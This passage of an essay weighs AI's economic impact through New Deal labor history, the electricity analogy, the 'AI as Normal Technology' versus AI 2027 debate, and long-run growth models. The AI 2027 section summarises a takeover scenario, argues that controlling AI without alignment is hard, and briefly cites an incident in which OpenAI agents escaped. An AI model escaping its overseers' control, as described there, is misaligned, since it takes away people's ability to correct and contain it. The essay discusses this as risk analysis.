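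They might not do so again. A new cotton mill raised the demand for workers because its machines needed people to run them. If AI can run itself, building more of it need not raise anyone's wages, and Allen's mechanism would not end the pause. Studies of AI's effect on jobs are still too mixed to show whether this has begun. This possibility is a better argument for a wealth fund than the New Deal is, because a citizen with shares in AI companies gains from AI even if it makes their labor worthless.

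### How workers got the laws

Laws changed much that wages alone could not, such as child labor, working hours and support for people without work, but they came slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and Parliament took decades to respond.

| British reform | Year | Years after Arkwright's mill |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors, and a ban on children under nine in most textile mills | 1833 | 62 |
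| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 76 |
| Votes for many urban working men | 1867 | 96 |
| Legal status for trade unions | 1871 | 100 |
| Unemployment insurance in some industries | 1911 | 140 |

The United States was no faster. Its first successful water-powered cotton mill opened in 1790, and Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act 148 years later.

OpenAI's claim that "democratic societies can respond to technological upheaval with ambition" leaves out the people who resisted. For much of the period in the table, Britain wasn't a democracy in any modern sense. In 1819, cavalry charged a peaceful Manchester crowd demanding the vote and killed more than a dozen people. In 1842, more than three million people signed a petition to give all men the vote, and Parliament rejected it. In the United States, the Wagner Act followed a year of large and often violent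 strikes. Even then, General Motors recognized the autoworkers' union only in 1937, after workers occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days.

OpenAI's plan includes unions as partners in trials of the shorter week, but it doesn't discuss what happens if employers refuse. Good ideas alone did not persuade mill owners and carmakers to grant shorter hours or recognize unions.

Axios (2026) wrote that Altman was doing something "no tech titan has ever done" by publishing a blueprint for how government should tax and redistribute the wealth from his own technology. The history of the New Deal includes a looser precedent. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, published a plan for industry that included pensions and unemployment insurance for workers. It would also have let companies coordinate production and prices through trade associations under federal supervision.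 A 1933 law adopted a version of this coordination, and industries wrote their own codes of competition until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935. Unemployment insurance and pensions came in separate legislation that year. Swope's plan shows that a company's blueprint can influence reform, but also that the parts most useful to business may come first.

Strikes worked because factories couldn't run without workers. In *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, Angelo (2026) reports that Altman told Axios about a "senior Republican" who feared that AI would give capital "way too much leverage" over labor. If that is right, workers are about to lose the bargaining power that won them much of the last social contract, and would have to rely on their votes. This is a good reason to write new rules early, while employers still need people. OpenAI deserves some credit for raising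 the subject before most of the disruption it predicts, whereas earlier reformers were decades late.

### Starting a debate or avoiding rules

Critics doubted that OpenAI meant to see its ideas become law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the ideas would take enormous political effort and wouldn't simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, reports that he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". On this view, a company can spend years discussing proposals such as a four-day week while lawmakers pass nothing that binds it.

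OpenAI's political record gives the criticism some force. Goldman reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety and transparency law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, liked the paper's ideas on audits and incident reports, and hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Altman's position has also changed. Angelo recalls that Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023 and two years later wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

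Some of the proposals would also help OpenAI's business. *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats*, in The New Republic, observes that calling AI an economic necessity is a good way to win paying subscribers, and that OpenAI wants public help to expand the power grid it depends on. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that the company was under pressure from its upcoming public share sale. From the other political side, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026) welcomes the deregulation OpenAI proposes but rejects the redistribution as old ideas that have already failed.

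OpenAI's answer is that it wanted its ideas to start a serious debate. Altman told Axios that some of them would be good and some bad. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June. In August the company gave 14 outside projects a total of $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus credits for using its models. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that technology companies shouldn't make these choices alone. The recipients include the Tax Foundation, which will study how AI changes the tax base, and the Progressive Policy Institute, which will design insurance that pays out when a whole occupation declines. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum, which makes it harder to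 dismiss the grants as a way of buying agreement.

Starting a debate is a fair defense against the complaint that the ideas are vague. It is a weaker defense against the objection from Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, who told Goldman that people had already said all of this at the nine AI forums the Senate held in 2023 and 2024. It doesn't answer Leicht's objection at all, because a company can start a debate and lobby against the rules at the same time. He suggested that the industry instead put its political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. That would be easy to observe, because OpenAI would be lobbying for higher taxes on capital gains and on its own profits.

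## Electricity and normal technology

In calling for a new social contract, OpenAI assumes that AI will soon break with everything that came before. Other comparisons present AI as an enormous technology, but of a kind that people have absorbed before. Electricity is the most popular of these comparisons, and its history is now the main argument for expecting AI to change the world slowly.

### Power stations and transistors

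Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, popularized the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in a talk at Stanford in January 2017. He said that electricity had changed almost every industry a century earlier, and that he had trouble thinking of one that AI wouldn't change in the next several years. A year later, Sundar Pichai compared AI with both fire and electricity, and added that people had also needed to learn to cope with fire's dangers.

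Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (February 2025) compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread into nearly every part of the economy. He writes that people rarely think about transistors or the companies that make them, and that the gains are very widely distributed. AT&T's laboratory invented the transistor in 1947, and an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced the company to license its existing patents for free. Altman doesn't mention the settlement, which is one reason the gains spread so widely. If AI is like the transistor, its benefits may also spread widely only if someone forces its owners to share.

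In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Electricity is still metered, largely because nuclear fuel was cheap but the plants were expensive. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses once machines can build datacenters. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar would buy the power for nearly 20,000 queries. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more power than one query does.

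Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls datacenters "AI factories". He compares them to power stations, which took in water and produced electricity, and says AI factories take in data and electricity and produce tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models process. Nvidia sells the equipment for these datacenters, and the term makes them sound like a source of income instead of an expense. But the value of a power station's output depends on what customers can do with it, and for decades many factory owners did little with electricity.

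### What makes a technology general purpose

*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives the standard account of technologies like electricity. A general purpose technology spreads widely, improves for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Economists call this last property innovational complementarity. Electric motors, for example, made it worthwhile to invent the refrigerator, which in turn made it worthwhile to reorganize how shops sold food.

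This produces a feedback loop. Better motors lead to better appliances, which increase demand for motors and so fund further improvements. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the loop usually starts late and runs too slowly. The inventor of the motor captures only part of the value that refrigerators create, and so invests less than would be best for everyone. Each industry that uses motors also ignores how its purchases help the others. The inventor and these industries therefore each have a reason to wait, even though all would gain if they invested at the same time.

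The early investment can also make a technology look worse than it is. Suppose a company takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls by about 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls, even though the company is building something valuable. If the redesign later raises output by 30%, productivity seems to jump. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The idea is sensible, but people can use it to excuse disappointing results indefinitely unless they set a date by which the gains should appear.

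### Why the electric motor took forty years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Three years later the economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that people in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. By 1899, only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. That share reached about half around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half the acceleration.

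The design of 1880s factories helps explain why this took so long. One large steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft. Factories had several stories to keep everything close to the engine. The whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire floor.

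At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required and change the layout without rebuilding the power system. They could also use cheap single-story buildings with more light.

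The new design required new buildings, but most of the old ones still worked, and their owners had no reason to knock them down. It therefore spread mainly as industries grew and old plants wore out. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to build for electricity, and power had to become cheaper and more reliable.

If AI took as long as electricity, about 40 years, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its main effect on productivity would come in the 2060s. But there are good reasons to expect a shorter delay. Computers took only about 25 years, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth around 1995. People can use chatbots without laying new cables. AI can also help redesign a factory, which a motor couldn't, by drafting the new layout, writing the software and training the staff. But it can't make an old building wear out sooner or persuade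 a manager to give up a department, so it would shorten some parts of the delay much more than others.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based their view of AI on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call the title a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its transformative effects to take decades.

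*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies in its second sentence, so "normal" does not mean small. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Still, readers can take the word as reassurance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, acknowledges that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the word from a different position, as a critic of AI in schools.

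In their argument about speed, they divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. The examples come from Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which also present factory electrification as the model.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; some knowledge needs real-world experiments |
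| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | An able model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software made to fit each person | Organizations and laws have to change, often all together |

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have the most serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes to make decisions about them. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn through a similar feedback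 loop because developers could not let them crash over and over.

Adaptation can take the longest because no single user can bring it about. The 2025 guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

### Control, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, because that is what matters for society. People have always gained power through tools, they argue, which is why a person today is far more powerful than a hunter-gatherer with much the same brain. AI adds to the power of whoever controls it, so they expect more and more human work to consist of deciding what AI should do, checking it and stopping it when necessary. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan,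 takes its title from this idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means spreading defenses through society so that a single failure isn't a disaster. They don't want people to rely on making the AI itself good, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a thief. The best protections against fraudulent email are spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites and employees who know what to look for. The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

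The economic and safety arguments are largely separate, as the 2025 guide points out, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Slow adoption by careful institutions doesn't protect against reckless people, because a terrorist doesn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures.

### The replies from AI 2027

Two weeks before the essay, another group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years and becomes superintelligent. It ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group, which includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

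The reply argues that the essay focuses on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may avoid modern AI for predicting sepsis, but it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. People can start using a chatbot without an installation project because it is so general and so similar to a human assistant. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armies, so slow adoption in law firms makes little difference if AI speeds up research inside the AI companies.

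The 2025 guide answers that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its availability doesn't show how much they use it or for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. Another survey found that 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree about how much doctors use AI now, which helps explain why they disagree about 2035.

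The AI Futures Project also doubts the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that today's AI learns inefficiently from experience. This is a good argument about driving, but it is weaker for medicine, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see how patients respond to treatment.

On safety, the AI Futures Project compares the essay's proposed defenses to using a good password against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals, but not an opponent that is much more capable and will try anything. Spy agencies can't rely on passwords, so they also work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The escape of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident makes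 that difficult to believe.

The essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because the true chance might be zero and nobody has a sound way to estimate it. The reply compares this with early 2020, when some people thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to plan for because it depended on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that resilience is a form of preparation that also helps with other dangers.

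The two groups disagree most about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so better software can't remove them. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and cheaper. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world and not just in a laboratory. Both groups also forecast that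 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

### Since the advances of 2026

That forecast already looks doubtful. The AI had a human partner on the Riemann proof, but in October OpenAI posted papers with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received most of its problems in a single prompt. Mathematics arguably isn't science because it needs no experiments, and that distinction fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that contact with the real world is the hard part. But both groups failed to predict how soon AI would make discoveries of any kind.

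*AI 2027* was too hasty in other ways. A self-assessment of its forecasts for 2025 found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it. One co-author told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *Plan A* calls for a treaty to produce something like the gradual pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from bottlenecks.

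Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their position. In a speech to AI researchers that month, Narayanan called their framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement, but added that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

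Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who cite a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, the next step is to ask which trials could safely be faster. Amodei asks the same thing about drug regulation, although they cite his compressed century as an example of ignoring bottlenecks. That criticism seems unfair because his essay discusses bottlenecks at length, even if his forecast is too optimistic.

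The safety argument has persuaded fewer people than the economic one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), judges how extraordinary a measure is by whether it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait meets the first two criteria but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it.

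"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would work worse for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are well known and rivals can catch up within months. This argument is less convincing for the very best models, which need vast numbers of advanced chips, than for last year's models, which keep getting cheaper to copy. Society would need resilience against the older models whatever governments do about the frontier.

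Some critics reject the whole comparison. *AI is not normal technology* correctly objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. Water also heats up gradually before it boils. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. That is most of the disagreement, but the speed of the change also matters. A 40-year-old would face a different problem if the change took six years rather than sixty, even if the result were the same.

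### A test from forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the thesis, because they expect slow effects even if abilities advance quickly. This makes the thesis hard to refute. To their credit, they also made a falsifiable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be exactly at the human level, since new methods have kept improving human forecasting.

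In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* provides a better test by comparing teams, with ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

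The prediction has narrowly held so far. If people really are near the limit, the bots should level off at about their current performance, but if the bots keep improving at anything like last year's rate, they will be well ahead of people by the end of 2027.

### More code, but how much more software?

Programming is the best place to look for AI's early effects, because programmers adopted it sooner and more fully than almost anyone. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

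Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, nothing else sped up, and releases rose 1.3-fold as a result. By Amdahl's law, writing code would have been only roughly 36% of the work of producing a release. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and getting other people to agree. Speeding up only the coding resembles what factories did when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

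*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise. So an organization that decides to change can get much more out of its programmers without an obvious loss of quality. But code changes are only a step toward something useful, and the study doesn't show that customers got twice as much.

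Both findings fit the normal-technology view, at least for software that people download. They are less reassuring about AI research, where the code is often for the company's own experiments and needs no customers.

### Young workers first

If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, jobs should change slowly, and so far most have. The clearest signs of trouble are among people starting their careers. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

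AI would plausibly affect young workers first, because a company that is unsure about AI can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss people, and beginners often do the routine tasks that AI does well. But other causes could produce a similar pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This suggests that the job market is weak for young people in general.

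None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to bring harms such as inequality, as earlier technologies did. If the gap spread within a few years to experienced workers in many occupations, that would count against their view. Steady totals offer little comfort, because someone who can't get a first job doesn't appear in the layoff figures, and companies that stop training beginners will eventually run short of experts, unless AI has replaced the experts too.

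### AI Plus

China has made diffusion a national policy. Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to bring AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of new AI-enabled devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

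The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work influenced Narayanan and Kapoor, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general purpose technologies widely, and not necessarily by inventing them. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained far more ordinary engineers who could put new machines to use. If Ding is right, having the best model a few months before rivals may matter less than Amodei's talk of a race suggests, unless the leader's AI starts improving itself very quickly.

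The targets set an extremely fast pace compared with electrification. American factories took about thirty years to go from under 5% electric power to nearly 80%. But China's targets count devices and agents, which is deployment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. An official can meet a 70% target by installing chatbots even where nobody uses them. Ding argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, so China may struggle most with the most important part of the plan.

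## Long-run growth records, models and forecasts

The history of electricity suggests that AI will take decades to change the economy. Some researchers conclude the opposite from a much longer history, because growth has sped up enormously before. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which seems normal today but is extremely fast by the standards of the last 10,000 years.

### Foragers, farmers and factories

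In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides two million years of human history into periods of steady growth that he calls modes. Within a mode, the economy doubles at roughly regular intervals until a way of life with faster growth takes over. Hanson found that three modes fit the record well.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the mode before |
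|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150 times faster than animal brains had grown |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 250 times faster |
| Industry | About AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times faster |

The date for industry looks odd because the transition in Hanson's preferred fit is very gradual. Industry overtakes the older mode only around 2020, and actual growth is still rising toward its final speed.

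Hanson then considered a new growth mode that was faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table. The economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, depending on the factor. If it doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called such suggestions "fantastic", but noted that accurate predictions of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

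Using only data up to 1900, a simpler version of the model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

But three transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and one of them relies on comparing an economy with the size of animal brains. The simpler version of Hanson's model fits the full record almost as well and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson's methods for dating the next growth mode give years from 1963 to 2162. The preferred version also implies that the world economy should have been growing by almost 6% a year in 2020, but recent growth has been slower. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expected a new mode within a century or so, with the economy doubling every month or faster.

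### Infinite output by 2047

Other researchers see a single accelerating curve instead of separate modes. In the best-known example, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way.

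The curve was based on a serious idea. Crowding usually harms animals, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might support itself better and grow even faster. The curve worked well for three decades. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was about 5.3 billion. But it gives nearly 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual population, because it does not account for people choosing to have fewer children.

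Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, applied the same kind of curve to world output. Its equation is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is the value of everything the world produces in a year, dY/dt is how fast that value is rising, and a and b are constants chosen to fit history. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, which is aY^b. If b is zero, the economy grows by the same percentage every year, but if b is above zero, that percentage rises as the economy gets bigger.

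Any b above zero makes output infinite within a finite time. Suppose b is 1 and the economy is growing by 3% a year. It takes about 17 years to double. Its growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes about 8 years and the one after that about 4. The total never goes past 33 years, however many doublings you add. In general,

years until infinity = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

Even if b were only 0.01, output would become infinite in about 3,300 years. An *r* above 1 has the same effect on AI software.

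No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. It leaves out whatever would stop the acceleration. For instance, it ignores natural resources and the time inventions take to spread around the world. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulation, the economy grew rapidly, used them up and collapsed. He compares the infinity to the failure of classical physics near the speed of light, where effects that are negligible at lower speeds begin to matter.

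Roodman also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and simulated thousands of possible histories. Starting from 2019, economic output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of them, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

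The model fits long-run history well but misses two important periods. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break than part of a smooth acceleration, which favors Hanson's separate modes. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman's figures imply that b is about 0.56, and a curve with that b that reaches infinity in 2047 needs growth of nearly 9% in 2026, about three times the actual rate. Recent growth is also too slow for Hanson's model.

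### Guesses about the distant past

Both models depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BC by multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so output estimates for earlier years mostly reflect population estimates. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, jokingly admitted that they occasionally made numbers up.

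The evidence for Hanson's foraging mode is even weaker. He had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, the earlier one inferred from genetic evidence, so steady growth over that long period is more an assumption than a finding.

Errors in the data probably don't change the overall pattern. Even if output in 10,000 BC was a tenth of Roodman's figure, average growth over the farming era was still well under 0.1% a year. But we can't tell from the data whether growth rose in steps or along a smooth curve. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky treats both as possible, but considers it undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution.

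### Why 2% growth has to end

Karnofsky's argument in *This Can't Go On* doesn't rely on ancient data. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year, roughly the pace of the richest countries, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

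Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* reports that some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. The objection is fair up to a point, because a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. But it is hard to imagine how one atom's share of music could be worth more than everything people now produce.

If energy use also keeps growing, the limits come much sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that with 2% annual growth in energy use, waste heat would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

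Karnofsky considers three ways steady growth could end. It could fade out, a catastrophe could stop it, or it could accelerate until it reached physical limits. His arithmetic shows that people shouldn't treat 2% growth as a law of nature, which weakens the common objection that fast growth must be impossible because nobody has seen it. It doesn't show which ending is most likely or that any of them will happen soon, since ordinary growth could continue for another thousand years and still be well within his 8,200-year limit.

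### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It illustrates this by imagining the inventions and events from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would follow the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

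The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total research capacity is growing about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in effective computing power used for training, about tenfold, by the growth in computing power for running models, about 2.5-fold. They assume that ten times as much effective training produces AI that can do about ten times as much thinking, which is very hard to check.

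They then estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas also get harder to find, and the easy ones would be used up ten times as fast. To keep up the pace, research effort would have to grow by another 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two figures gives a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

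MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for 300 years of progress. Growth over the decade could be several thousand times smaller and still be enough for a century of progress.

The argument is more vulnerable on experiments. To account for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula for research that gives thinking a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment a weight of 30%. In this formula, extra thinking can make up for scarce equipment without limit, so if equipment stays fixed, ten million times as much thinking counts as about 79,000 times as much research. But economists also use a formula in which thinking can't replace equipment as easily. With the same weights and an elasticity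 of substitution of 0.5 (a measure of how easily one input can replace another), ten million times as much thinking counts as only 3.3 times as much research, and even infinite thinking would count for hardly any more. The argument requires a 600-fold increase, which the first formula far exceeds but the second comes nowhere near, and nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the equipment wouldn't stay fixed, because people would have strong reasons to build more of it and eventually robots could run the experiments. AI could also design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These are good reasons to expect more than a 3.3-fold gain, though building laboratories takes time. They also tried a harsher model suggested by Philip Trammell, in which each extra researcher finds less to do in parallel. They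 concede that in this model "the case no longer seems clear".

Their century is also an average across all fields. They write that it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced fast enough. That would help patients much less than Amodei's compressed century, which is mainly about medicine.

### When machines do the work

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. According to the main argument, AI could cause such growth by removing the shortage of workers.

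Today a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone produces much less than twice as much, because it has too few people to run them. For most of history, growth could produce more workers, since more food allowed more people to survive, and a larger population had more ideas. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI and robots could do all human work, companies could build their workers in factories, and the loop would return. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes capital that produces output, which pays for more capital.

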